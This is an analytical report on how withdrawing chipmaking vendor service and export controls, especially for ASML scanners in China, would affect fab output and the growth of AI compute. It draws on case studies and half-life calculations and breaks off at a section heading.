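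In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for sharing their files with a person in Russia. The files contained information for setting up chip production lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). NL Times' *Court sentences Russian man to 3 years in prison* reports that he had copied them from his employer's servers over a year and a half. He denied the charges, according to The Insider, and the court acquitted him of taking payment, according to Newsday.

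This conviction shows that one employee can carry a good deal of documentation past export controls. It is not evidence that the files helped Mikron or any other Russian fab repair a machine. Instructions for setting up a production line also don't provide the experience needed to diagnose a fault on one.

Russian fabs benefited from using the PAS 5500, which ASML still supports in other countries. ASML also sells refurbished units, so spare parts are plentiful, particularly in China, according to EMSNow's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*. The sanctions stopped ASML from dealing with Russia, but smugglers could still get parts through the worldwide trade. If ASML ended support for a model everywhere, that trade would shrink as the existing parts wore out.

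### Unfinished and running fabs compared

| | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | YMTC, 2022 | Russian fabs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they lost | American vendors and ASML, new foreign tools, materials, UMC's help | American vendors' service and new tools; some American staff | Legal purchases of Western tools and parts |
| State of the fab | Pilot line at a twelfth of planned output | Running, with its own advanced products | Running, on tools from the 1990s and 2000s |
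| What happened | Stopped within about five months; partly revived from 2022 | Third in the world by shipments in 2026 | Apparently kept running; output unknown |
| Who still helped | Naura; later Huawei | ASML, Japanese vendors, Chinese parts makers | Parts dealers, mostly through China |

A running fab should cope better than Jinhua did. Its technicians have worked beside the vendors' engineers for years, it has records of how each tool behaves when working properly, and it can take parts from one machine to repair another. It also earns money from its chips while it learns. Jinhua had much less of all this because it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line.

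But only one of the three cases involves an unfinished fab, and new Chinese chipmakers sometimes fail without a comparable ban. Hongxin, a start-up in Wuhan, obtained an older ASML lithography machine in 2019 and hired Chiang Shangyi, one of Taiwan's most famous semiconductor engineers. He left the following year and called his time there "a nightmare", according to NPR. The company's founders had little technical knowledge, and the project collapsed. Jinhua was a more serious venture, with an experienced partner and a working pilot line, but it could still have failed even if its vendors had stayed.

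### Other explanations for the difference

Every withdrawal came with a ban on new tools, which hurt an unfinished fab far more than a working one. Jinhua needed many more machines to go from 5,000 wafers a month to 60,000, so the ban would have ruined its plan even if the vendor engineers had stayed. YMTC could keep making chips with the tools it had. The difference between the two cases may therefore reflect their need for new tools more than their need for service.

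A newer case may help separate the effect of blocking new tools from the effect of withdrawing service. According to TrendForce, the Commerce Department sent individual suppliers letters in 2026 restricting shipments to the foundry Hua Hong, including to Fab 8a, which is believed to be still under construction. If Fab 8a stalls while vendors continue to service Hua Hong's older fabs, that would suggest blocking new tools is enough to stop an unfinished fab.

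Stockpiled parts probably helped YMTC at first. When the American engineers left, a person familiar with the matter expected the company to keep some production lines running on stored components, according to *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics. A stockpile could hide the effect of a cut-off for months, but it less convincingly explains almost four years of production, because etching steadily wears out parts. By 2026 YMTC must have been getting many of its parts from somewhere else, legally or not.

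State money gave YMTC time to learn to do its vendors' work. China's national chip fund and other investors gave it 38.6 billion yuan in capital at its founding in 2016, and its capital has since grown to 113.2 billion, according to Toyo Keizai's *〈アップルも採用検討か〉中国メモリーメーカーYMTCがキオクシア超え世界シェア3位に浮上､技術力と生産能力のすごみ*. A private company might not have survived the slump of 2022 and 2023 while also taking on that work. But the state also spent heavily on Jinhua without saving it, so money seems to help only a fab that already has tools and people to spend it on.

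Since then, the AI boom has made memory so profitable that YMTC can afford to run its fabs inefficiently. Tom's Hardware reports that it earned 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a profit margin of 71 percent. At such margins, a fab can discard many spoiled wafers, pay high prices for parts and still make money. If memory prices fell sharply, the cost of working without American service might become much more visible.

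The most serious complication is that some vendors stayed. ASML left Jinhua but continued to service many machines in China after 2022, and Japanese vendors also stayed. Jinhua and YMTC therefore differed both in how complete their fabs were and in whether they could get help with their scanners, and these two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

The Russian fabs are the only evidence that a running fab can continue without its lithography vendor. They apparently did so with obsolete machines that had a large second-hand market, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese fabs would manage with immersion scanners, which are newer, more complex and much scarcer second-hand. Bloomberg's *ASML Faces Tighter Dutch Restrictions on Servicing Chip Equipment in China* (2023) warned that Dutch controls on repairs and spare parts could reduce Chinese fabs' existing capacity over time.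 That prediction has not been properly tested, because the Dutch government has let ASML continue its servicing.

None of these cases involved a total service cut-off at a fab that runs EUV tools. YMTC lost some of its vendors, and the Russian fabs lost nearly all of theirs, but neither had an EUV scanner. Jinhua came closest to losing every Western vendor at once, but it had barely begun production. A fab with EUV scanners would probably decline faster than YMTC did, because the light source needs frequent new parts from ASML. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which own most of these scanners, have more experienced engineers than YMTC had in 2022 and might make their spares last longer.

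## How chipmakers replace vendor service: observations from China

A fab that loses its vendor has to replace the vendor's engineers, spare parts, software, and the experts who take over when the local team is stuck. Chinese fabs already do without American vendors on many tools, but ASML still services their scanners. The evidence about scanners therefore comes mostly from what Chinese firms have tried with ASML still there, and from predictions of what would happen if it left.

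Most of China's ASML immersion scanners are the same model. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 scanners between 2012 and early 2026, and that 270 of them are NXT:1980i machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but doubts some of the group's other figures, and it is unclear how many of the machines are running. If the estimate is roughly right, an engineer who knows the NXT:1980i can work on almost four-fifths of the fleet. Most parts will also fit most machines, and anyone who copies a part has a large market for it.

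### Engineers who would stay

ChinaTalk argues that a service ban would not remove most of the people who do the work. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field service engineers directly in China instead of sending them from the Netherlands or Japan. Vendors also often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the vendors left, their engineers would still live near the fabs, which could hire them at a premium.

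This is probably right about routine work. At an average of roughly two support staff per machine, 343 scanners need about 700 people, and China's chip industry could manage even twice that number. The pool has probably grown, too. In March 2025 ASML said it would expand its maintenance centre in Beijing, according to a Chinese press report reposted on SemiWiki.

But local engineers may know less than their job titles suggest. ChinaTalk quotes an ASML job posting that requires candidates to have legal authorisation to access technology controlled by American export rules, which suggests that ASML cannot share everything with every local employee. ChinaTalk considers the requirement a minor obstacle, since few people other than Chinese engineers would apply for a field service job in Shanghai. It does acknowledge that ASML may send specialists from abroad for certain jobs, who would go home.

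Some local engineers would probably also stay with ASML, which could offer its best people work at the foreign-owned fabs that the MATCH Act exempts. A restricted fab could offer higher pay than ASML, but an engineer who hoped to work for a Western vendor again would have a reason to refuse.

### Parts and the DUV light source

ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, citing the light source in DUV scanners as an example. When this excimer laser wears out, the replacement usually comes from Cymer or Gigaphoton. If both stopped deliveries, a Chinese company such as Beijing RSLaser might supply the lasers instead.

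A replacement laser must keep its light within a very narrow band around the right wavelength, because a scanner's lens focuses slightly different wavelengths at different heights and a wider band would blur the image. It must also keep its pulse energy steady and exchange signals with the scanner's control system. ChinaTalk gives no example of an RSLaser source running in an ASML scanner, so the RSLaser source is best described as a candidate replacement.

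Some Chinese fabs may already have had to do without Cymer. In 2024, Tom's Hardware reported a bar on American content in some advanced scanners, which would seem to exclude lasers from Cymer's San Diego factory. If those scanners are still running, the fabs have either used older stock or obtained lasers and laser parts elsewhere, most likely from Gigaphoton. This suggests that fabs can tolerate losing one authorised supplier, but it doesn't show whether they could tolerate losing both.

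For other parts, fabs can turn to unauthorised suppliers. ChinaTalk describes this trade as rampant throughout the chip industry. Someone leaks a part's design to a company, which then makes and sells copies. Copying should work well for seals, cables and simple circuit boards, but much less well for a lens or a wafer stage, whose performance depends on polishing and calibration that a drawing does not fully describe. ChinaTalk gives no figures for how many parts fabs obtain this way.

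Press accounts from late 2025 claimed that Chinese fabs had gone further and upgraded older ASML scanners, using outside engineers and second-hand components. If these accounts are accurate, people outside ASML can replace an important component in a scanner and return the machine to production, which requires much the same skills as a difficult repair. But the upgrades are weaker evidence that China can make the parts itself, because second-hand components have to come from somebody else's scanner.

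Fabs could also take parts from their own machines. If they dismantled 27 of the 270 NXT:1980i scanners, they would have one spare of each module for every nine scanners still running, but they would lose a tenth of the scanners' total output. This would help most with parts that rarely fail and less with lasers, because the lasers in the dismantled machines would be partly worn too.

### Software

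Much of a scanner's precision depends on software that ASML controls. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* concludes that if ASML made installed immersion scanners less precise to satisfy American controls, it would most likely do so through a remote software update. Another update could restore the precision if Washington relaxed its rules.

A fab that disconnected its scanners before such an update arrived would presumably keep the software it already had. It would miss later corrections and bug fixes, but the scanners would not immediately get worse. If the fab then changed the hardware, a laser or sensor from a new supplier might need settings that the old software does not allow. Nobody seems to have published evidence that a Chinese firm has rewritten an ASML scanner's control software, so Chinese firms appear not to have replaced most of this input.

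Fabs can partly compensate by changing how they use their scanners. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* lists three ways to improve overlay without buying a better machine. A fab can limit the combinations of machines a wafer passes through, for example by returning it to the same scanner for layers that must line up. It can measure more wafers and feed the errors back as corrections. Or it can rework a bad layer by stripping the resist and exposing the wafer again before etching.

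Fabs everywhere use these methods, but sparingly, because they add cost or risk. Rework shows why. If a drifting scanner misplaces 20 percent of its exposures and the fab catches and repeats every one, the average number of exposures for each layer rises to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25.$$

The fab saves its wafers but needs a quarter more scanner time for those layers. A Chinese fab making chips for a strategic customer might accept this more readily than a commercial foundry would.

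### Expert help

Local engineers who changed employers would lose access to what ASML learns from its other customers' scanners. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) says that immersion scanners also produce machine data that the fabs running them cannot see. The author is pseudonymous and claims 30 years' experience in lithography, which readers cannot verify. If the claim about machine data is correct, a fab that hired ASML's whole local team could still lack some of the readings that experts use to trace a difficult fault.

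China could rebuild part of this advantage by having one organisation service all of its scanners. The obvious candidate is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed toolmaker that has absorbed teams from the Chinese lithography firms Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Suppose a particular fault occurs in each scanner once in 50 years on average. Engineers at a fab with 20 scanners would deal with it every two and a half years, while those at an organisation servicing all 343 would deal with it about seven times a year. The organisation could fairly quickly become good at fixing that fault, provided competing chipmakers let it into their fabs and shared their records.

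### Buying a Chinese tool instead

A fab can replace a broken machine instead of repairing it if another supplier makes a suitable one. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require. They might process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese toolmakers could not immediately replace every Tokyo Electron machine. Still, a fab with a broken etcher can turn to a Chinese supplier. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* likewise finds that Chinese firms have made progress in other kinds of chipmaking equipment, while lithography remains their most persistent bottleneck.

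Planned production of Chinese scanners is small compared with demand. Even Aishengna's target of 20 for 2027 is far below the 95 DUV systems TrendForce reports China imported in 2025. At 20 a year, replacing 343 immersion scanners would take about 17 years. Aishengna will presumably expand production, but most Chinese fabs will need to keep their ASML machines running for the rest of this decade.

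The Chinese scanners are also less capable. An earlier TrendForce report, citing Tom's Hardware, compares Yuliangsheng's machine to a scanner that ASML introduced in 2008 for 32-nanometre chips. Making chips below 10 nanometres would require redesigned scanners and several more years of development. Some critical parts still come from Japan, according to The Information, and delays at Chinese suppliers are slowing production. If Japan joined a ban on parts, the ban could delay China's replacement scanners as well as repairs to its existing ones.

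### The EUV prototype

The most ambitious Chinese attempt to do without ASML is an EUV machine. Mint's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, reprinted from The Economist, recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype earlier that year and were testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* adds that the team used components from older ASML machines. The engineers had been recruited under cover names, with signing bonuses of three to five million yuan (very roughly $400,000 to $700,000).

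The prototype had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but most experts consider that unrealistic and think a working Chinese EUV machine could be a decade away, according to Mint. They concede that China is progressing faster than they expected. The analyst Dylan Patel, cited by Lidovky.cz, is more optimistic and predicted in March 2026 that China would have a pre-commercial EUV machine by 2030.

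ASML's history shows how long the remaining work can take. It delivered its first production EUV system in 2013, and mass production of chips with EUV began only in 2019. According to Lidovky.cz, ASML took more than 13 years to get from a working prototype to a profitably made wafer. At the same pace, China would reach that point in 2038. China can save time by copying a design that is known to work, but its team lacks the help ASML had from the world's best suppliers and chipmakers.

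Gilli and colleagues accept that dismantling a scanner or hiring its engineers can reveal some design choices and speed up work on a component, but they doubt that either can show how to make the whole machine work. The prototype fits this argument, since former employees and salvaged parts have produced a laboratory machine but not yet a production tool.

Even a good Chinese EUV scanner would need materials tuned to it. Japanese-headquartered firms supply most of the EUV photoresist that fabs have approved for mass production. Each new resist has to pass long trials with the scanner and the surrounding process, partly because molecules escaping from the resist can contaminate the scanner's mirrors. Two or three companies make the mask blanks, the reflective plates that carry the circuit pattern. Gilli and colleagues conclude that China would have to solve the integration problem both inside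 the machine and across the materials it uses.

Even so, the engineers who assembled and tested the prototype have probably learned skills they would need to maintain a smuggled ASML machine. The prototype is therefore better evidence that China is gaining engineers who can service EUV machines than that it will soon have an EUV industry.

### Would a service ban help China copy scanners?

@lithos_graphein opposes the MATCH Act, arguing that ending service would give China what it needs to build its own immersion scanners. Schilling's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* relayed this argument in the German press. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports a related view from analysts that China's progress does not endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes.

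@lithos_graphein argues that technical quality alone does not win customers, because Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs. As long as Chinese fabs can buy some ASML scanners, they have little reason to help a domestic toolmaker improve an inferior one. A service ban would remove ASML but leave about 350 of its scanners, worth more than $25 billion, in China. Aishengna could then service them, take them apart and collect their operating data. @lithos_graphein believes Aishengna would learn from this how ASML improves its machines from one version to the next, which would eventually make export controls irrelevant.

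SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive Aishengna's first scanners in 2026, although ASML still sells to China and services its machines there. Chinese chipmakers, or the government behind them, evidently value a domestic supplier enough to try immature tools, so the claim that ASML's sales keep Chinese rivals out already looks too strong.

A Chinese fab can also dismantle a scanner it owns without a service ban. By @lithos_graphein's figures, each scanner is worth about $71 million, a small sum for a national programme, and losing one would reduce the fleet by only 0.3 percent. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* relays an unconfirmed story, originally in The National Interest, that Chinese engineers damaged an older DUV scanner while taking it apart, then called in ASML's technicians, who worked out what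 had happened. If the story is true, ASML's presence did not prevent the attempt, and the engineers could not put the machine back together without ASML.

The point about operating data is stronger. Running and repairing hundreds of scanners shows how the components behave together, which Gilli and colleagues consider so hard to learn, while taking one apart shows only what they look like. A Chinese firm that serviced the whole fleet would get some of the experience that taught ASML how they behave. Gilli and colleagues' own account therefore partly supports @lithos_graphein's warning, at least for immersion scanners.

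But Aishengna would not automatically get the data if ASML left. If the fabs cannot see it now, Chinese engineers would first have to get past whatever protects it. They would then have to interpret it without ASML's design models. A Chinese optics company also could not learn to polish a lens from the data. A commentator quoted by Asia Times claims that Chinese researchers are gradually mastering key components through reverse engineering, but others in the same article call copying ASML's immersion scanners exceptionally complex.

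A service ban would thus probably speed up Chinese scanner development, but by much less than @lithos_graphein fears. The essay also underplays a drawback of the ban for China. Chinese engineers would have to keep the scanner fleet producing chips while they learned from it, and every scanner they experimented on would be out of production.

The two sides also disagree about whether copying is good for China. Gilli and colleagues suggest that Western governments should encourage China to waste scarce engineers on copying machines it cannot reproduce. That strategy would be reasonable for EUV if they are right that copying teaches little. It would be riskier for immersion scanners, because Chinese fabs already own hundreds of working machines and Chinese firms have begun building their own.

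### The hardest input to replace

Parts are probably the hardest input to replace for immersion scanners, because the stock runs down with use even as a new service team improves with practice. A shortage of expert help would also make the parts shortage worse, since an engineer who cannot identify a fault may replace several modules before finding the bad one, and may damage a good one in the process.

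A Chinese laser that worked in ASML's scanners would remove one of the main reasons the machines stop. Fabs would need fewer replacement lenses and wafer stages, because these last longer, but Chinese substitutes for them are much less likely to be good enough. A fab cut off from its vendors might lose machines quickly at first if it could not get lasers, or much more slowly if RSLaser or smugglers supplied them.

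Memory makers would face this problem too, including YMTC, which has so far had to replace only its American vendors. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that YMTC and CXMT rely heavily on ASML and predicts that an abrupt end to ASML's servicing would reduce their capacity. For etching and deposition tools, no single input seems decisive, because a fab that runs out of parts can buy a Chinese machine.

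EUV scanners would be the hardest to maintain without ASML. No Chinese company is known to produce, in volume, the light-source parts that wear out quickly, and a fab would have no large second-hand market to buy from.

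## How fast a cut-off would slow compute: calculations

Two published estimates of how fast fabs would decline without vendor service have little support. ChinaTalk writes that "some experts" expect the advanced tools in Chinese fabs to be permanently inoperable within a year. It doesn't name the experts or explain their reasoning, and the same article later predicts that the fabs "will not screech to a halt" because their Chinese engineers would stay. IO+ expects yields to degrade within 12 to 18 months but gives no source.

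The two estimates also describe different things. An inoperable tool makes nothing, while a fab with degrading yields may still produce most of its chips. Converting each estimate into a half-life, the time in which output falls by half, shows how far apart they are. If "inoperable within a year" means 5 percent of output remains after 12 months, the half-life is just under 3 months. If "degrading" means a fab has lost 10 percent of its output after 15 months, the half-life is about 8 years. A loss of 20 percent would imply about 4 years. These percentages are guesses at what the estimates mean, but no reasonable reading brings the two half-lives close together.

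Real withdrawals don't settle the matter, since YMTC kept ASML's help and Jinhua had barely started production. The calculations below therefore try several half-lives.

### A half-life model

Suppose that every tool has the same chance each month of developing a fault that nobody can repair. The number of working tools then shrinks by a constant fraction each month, and the fab's output shrinks with it. At 5.6 percent a month, output halves in a year. If P is yearly output at the moment of the cut-off and h is the half-life in years, everything the fab makes from then on adds up to

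$$\int_0^\infty P \cdot 2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{P \cdot h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \cdot P \cdot h.$$

In an illustrative case, the existing stock is 100 units of compute and output starts at 130 units a year. If output then halved every 6, 12 or 24 months, it would add about 94, 188 or 375 units in total, before any old chips retire. Even with the fastest decline, the stock would nearly double. With a 12-month half-life, first-year output would be only 28 percent lower than if every tool had kept working.

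The additions are this large because most machines would still work normally the day after a cut-off.

### Current stock and output

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), which its *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Its estimates for individual chip types add up to about 16.5 million H100e sold between 2022 and September 2025, including 3.9 million in the last three months of that period. According to its *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the stock of chips sold since 2022 would reach about 57 million H100e at the end of 2026, and sales would be running at 49 million H100e a year.

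This extrapolation fits the newer figures reasonably well. It implies that the stock grew 2.7 times in 2026, and in November Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times over the past year. Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. A year later Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in a quarter. If TPUs still made up a fifth, total sales were 10 million H100e, compared with 9.7 million in the extrapolation. The match is partly luck, because TPU shipments had just doubled in a single quarter.

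The older *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a smaller stock of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, using a slightly different measure.

With 57 million H100e in stock and 49 million a year in output, the model gives:

| Half-life | Added after the cut-off | Total before retirements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35 million H100e | 92 million H100e |
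| 12 months | 71 million H100e | 128 million H100e |
| 24 months | 141 million H100e | 198 million H100e |

For each 100 units of existing compute, the additions are 62, 124 and 248, about a third less than in the illustration. An output of 130 for a stock of 100 implies faster growth than the industry has now. When a stock S grows steadily with a doubling time d, yearly output is S × ln 2 / d, and the formula for later output reduces to

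$$\text{compute added} = S \cdot \frac{h}{d}.$$

With a doubling time of nine months, a half-life of nine months would exactly double the stock. The illustration corresponds to a doubling time of about six and a half months. Epoch AI estimated seven months in January 2026. It now estimates nine and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

The effect of a cut-off looks much larger when compared with what would otherwise have happened. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock would be about 147 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 370 million a year later. With a cut-off at the end of 2026 and a half-life of 12 months, the stock would be 93 million and 110 million on those dates, or 37 percent less after one year and 70 percent less after two. A cut-off would therefore be a fairly good way to prevent the next few doublings, though it would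 do little to take away compute that anyone already has.

Retirements would eventually shrink the stock. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. If chips lasted five years on average and retired at a steady rate, then with a 12-month half-life the stock would peak at 81 million H100e about 19 months after the cut-off. The stock would probably last longer than this, because almost nine-tenths of it would be less than two years old at the cut-off, and owners who could not buy replacements would keep old chips longer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Newer chips replace older ones because they do more work per dollar and per watt, and a cut-off would mean fewer newer chips.

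### If only Chinese fabs lost service

The table assumes that every fab making AI processors and their memory loses service, including those of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The MATCH Act targets only China, where the quantities are far smaller. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei sold about 530,000 H100e of AI chips in 2025, less than 4 percent of the world total. China's whole stock at the end of 2025 was probably around 2 million H100e, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by then, roughly a third of the country's compute.

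If Huawei's output fell with a half-life of 12 months, the company would still add about 760,000 H100e in total, or 38 percent of that stock. Over two years, the cut-off would deprive China of about 490,000 H100e compared with steady production at the 2025 rate. Smugglers have probably already delivered more than that, so a service ban without better enforcement against smuggling could achieve little.

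The loss would be larger if Huawei's output were about to grow quickly, because the cut-off would also prevent that growth. The inputs are also rough. Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally, and its estimate of smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

### Delays and spare parts

Sales would continue at the old rate for a while after a cut-off. Finished dies would be waiting for packaging and testing, and fabs would have spare parts in stock. If these buffers kept sales steady for b years before the decline began, the total becomes

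$$P \cdot \left(b + \frac{h}{\ln 2}\right).$$

Three months of work after the fab and six months of spares give a nine-month buffer (b = 0.75). With a 12-month half-life, this buffer raises the compute added from 71 million to 107 million H100e. Although a chip can spend up to six months in production, unfinished wafers should not count towards the buffer because they still have to pass through the failing scanners and etchers.

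Six months of spares would be a large order for EUV fabs. Fomenkov reported in 2019 that droplet generators lasted 700 hours on average. At that rate, a scanner whose light source fired continuously would need six replacements in six months, and the 314 scanners in operation would need about 2,000. The real number is probably lower, because newer generators may last longer and sources pause between exposures. But ASML would certainly notice orders on that scale. Fabs with only DUV scanners could stockpile more discreetly, because those scanners don't need droplet generators.

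### One failing type of tool

The model so far treats all tools alike, but a shortage of one type limits the output of the whole line. Suppose a fab's scanners have no spare capacity and a half-life of 12 months, while its inspection tools have 50 percent more capacity than the fab needs but a half-life of only 6 months. The scanners limit output for the first seven months. After that the inspection tools limit it, and output halves every six months. In total, the fab makes a third less than it would if only the scanners limited output. Applied to the global figures, this reduces 71 million H100e to 47 million.

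The model should therefore use the half-life of the worst-affected tool type, after allowing for its spare capacity. This makes ChinaTalk's figure of one year somewhat more believable than it first appears. Even if most tools kept working for years, the line could stop because nobody could fix the few that measure overlay.

The same reasoning applies across factories. According to Epoch AI, output of AI chips grows only as fast as the slowest link in the supply chain, and high-bandwidth memory was perhaps that link in late 2025. A government might therefore slow AI compute about as much by withdrawing service from memory fabs alone as by withdrawing it from foundries too.

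### AI's share of advanced wafers

A foundry losing capacity could protect its AI customers by cutting other production first. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023 and would use no more than about 40 percent by 2027. If AI chips used the full 40 percent and had priority for every wafer, their output could hold steady until the foundry had lost 60 percent of its capacity. If capacity halved every 12 months, AI output would start to fall after 16 months, and the total compute added would be about 135 million H100e, almost double the basic estimate.

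This would require memory and packaging to keep up. Memory makers could move some capacity from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, although the conversion itself would need working tools. Packaging has less capacity to move, because TSMC's advanced packaging lines already serve mostly AI chips. Even so, buyers of phones and laptops would probably feel a global cut-off well before AI companies did, and their objections might end it before it had slowed AI much.

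### Halting installations instead

A government could let vendors keep servicing existing tools but stop them from installing new ones. ASML sells up to 48 EUV scanners a year and counts 314 in operation, so a halt on installations would prevent the fleet from growing by about 15 percent a year. If AI compute output also stopped growing, it would stay at 49 million H100e a year, or 98 million over two years. A service cut-off with a 12-month half-life would allow 53 million over the same period. The installation halt would slow compute less, but its effect doesn't depend on an unknown half-life.

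AI output would probably keep growing for some time, however. The scanner fleet grows by 15 percent a year while the compute sold grows by 150 percent, so most of the growth must come from elsewhere. Chips improve, AI takes a larger share of wafers, and companies add packaging and memory lines. A rough calculation shows how few scanners AI processors need. Dean forecast that AI chips made in 2026 would take up as much silicon as 16 million H100s. Assume 30 good chips of that size per wafer, 20 EUV exposures for each wafer, and 700,000 exposures a year from each scanner:

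$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{30} \times \frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 15 \text{ scanners.}$$

That is about 5 percent of the fleet and a third of ASML's annual output. Doubling the forecast would raise the figure only to 30 machines. The calculation leaves out the EUV exposures that memory chips need, but there would have to be very many of them to change the conclusion. ASML's production rate limits advanced chipmaking as a whole, but it won't limit the growth of AI compute until AI has displaced most other users of advanced wafers.

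Dean expects each unit of AI chip area to become 1.35 times more powerful a year. To sustain growth of 2.5 times a year, AI would then need about 1.85 times as many wafers each year. If AI's share of capacity started at Dean's ceiling of 40 percent, AI would use all existing capacity after about 18 months. A halt to EUV installations may start to limit compute growth around then, or later if AI's share is lower.

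A halt that covered every vendor would slow compute sooner. Memory and packaging plants, which have recently limited compute the most, expand mainly by installing tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and others. Stopping the installation of etching, deposition and packaging tools would probably slow AI more in the first year than stopping EUV scanners.

### AI that does only desk work

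AI could in principle loosen these limits by making chipmakers more productive. An AI that could do all of a fab's desk work, but none of its physical work, would plan construction, search for the causes of defects and write training courses much faster than people do. It would still have to wait for test wafers. A process change can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and engineers often learn this only when wafers reach the end of the line, months after entering it. ASML's suppliers would still have to polish mirrors, and builders would have to wait for concrete to cure.

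So chipmaking would probably grow only modestly faster. If desk automation let ASML build 30 percent more EUV scanners, its output would rise from 48 to 62 a year, and the fleet would grow by 20 percent a year instead of 15. This argument covers only factories, not whether AI could design better chips or find ways to train models with less compute, both of which need far less new equipment.

Desk automation might do more to weaken the effect of a service cut-off than to expand chipmaking. Some tools stay out of action because nobody can identify the fault, and finding a fault from logs and sensor readings is largely desk work. If better diagnosis let the fab's technicians fix a third of the faults that would otherwise be permanent, a half-life of 12 months would become 18, and the compute added after a cut-off would rise from 71 million to 106 million H100e. The gain would be smaller in a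 fab that had run out of parts, because better diagnosis would not supply a missing laser or collector.

### The input that matters most

The table below changes one input at a time. In the baseline, output starts at 49 million H100e a year and declines with a half-life of 12 months, adding 71 million H100e in total.

| Input | Range tried | Compute added (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3 months to 8 years | 18 to 566 |
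| Output at the cut-off | 33 to 74 million H100e a year | 47 to 106 |
| Priority for AI chips | None, to first claim on all wafers | 71 to 135 |
| Spare parts and unsold chips | None, to nine months | 71 to 107 |
| A second, faster-failing tool type | Present or absent | 47 to 71 |
| Better chip designs | None, to 10 percent a year | 71 to 82 |

The half-life matters far more than the other inputs. Its range comes from the two published estimates, and the high end is not a forecast, since nobody can predict a fab's output decades ahead. The range for output follows Epoch AI, whose 90 percent intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The assumed gain from better designs is small because Dean attributes much of the expected improvement in Nvidia's next chips to a newer TSMC process, which a fab without vendors would struggle to introduce.

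The model also assumes that output eventually falls to zero, as it would if ChinaTalk's experts were right that broken tools never run again. If engineers learned to repair some of the tools, output could level off above zero. Suppose output falls toward a floor of 30 percent of its original level, with the remaining gap halving each year. After five years the fabs would have added 121 million H100e, compared with 69 million without the floor, and they would go on adding about 15 million a year. Over a decade, the level of the floor would affect total output more than whether the half-life was 6 or 12 months.

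If each of the 5 percent of issues that local teams can't resolve would permanently disable a scanner without outside help, a scanner with one issue a week would have a half-life of about 3 months, and one with an issue a month about 14 months. The half-life would be longer if many of those issues only slow the machine down, and shorter if local teams depend on parts they could no longer get. ASML presumably knows how often each kind of issue occurs but has not published the numbers, which could narrow the range considerably.

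## Whether machines can do the service work: trials and products

A fab cut off from its vendors' engineers would lose output more slowly if machines could do some of their work. A repair has six steps: detecting that a tool is going wrong, diagnosing the fault, planning the job, getting access to the faulty part, replacing it, and requalifying the tool. Fabs already use software and robots for detection and diagnosis, and Lam Research sells a robot that replaces some worn parts in its own tools. But nobody seems to have published a trial in which machines carried out all six steps. Almost every performance figure comes from a company that sells the product or uses it.

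### Moving wafers and repairing tools

When people call a fab fully automated, they usually mean that machines move the wafers, which travel from tool to tool in sealed pods. People are barely present in the cleanest rooms of the newest fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. Repair is much harder to automate because every type of tool comes apart differently and most are laid out for human arms, whereas a wafer carrier makes the same trip thousands of times through a space built for it.

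The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its older fabs over the next few years. In a video the company showed in March 2026, a humanoid loaded a wafer carrier into a machine. Tom's Hardware points out that newer fabs already do this with purpose-built equipment. The robots would help decades-old factories catch up with newer ones, but loading carriers does not bring them closer to repairing tools.

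### Detection

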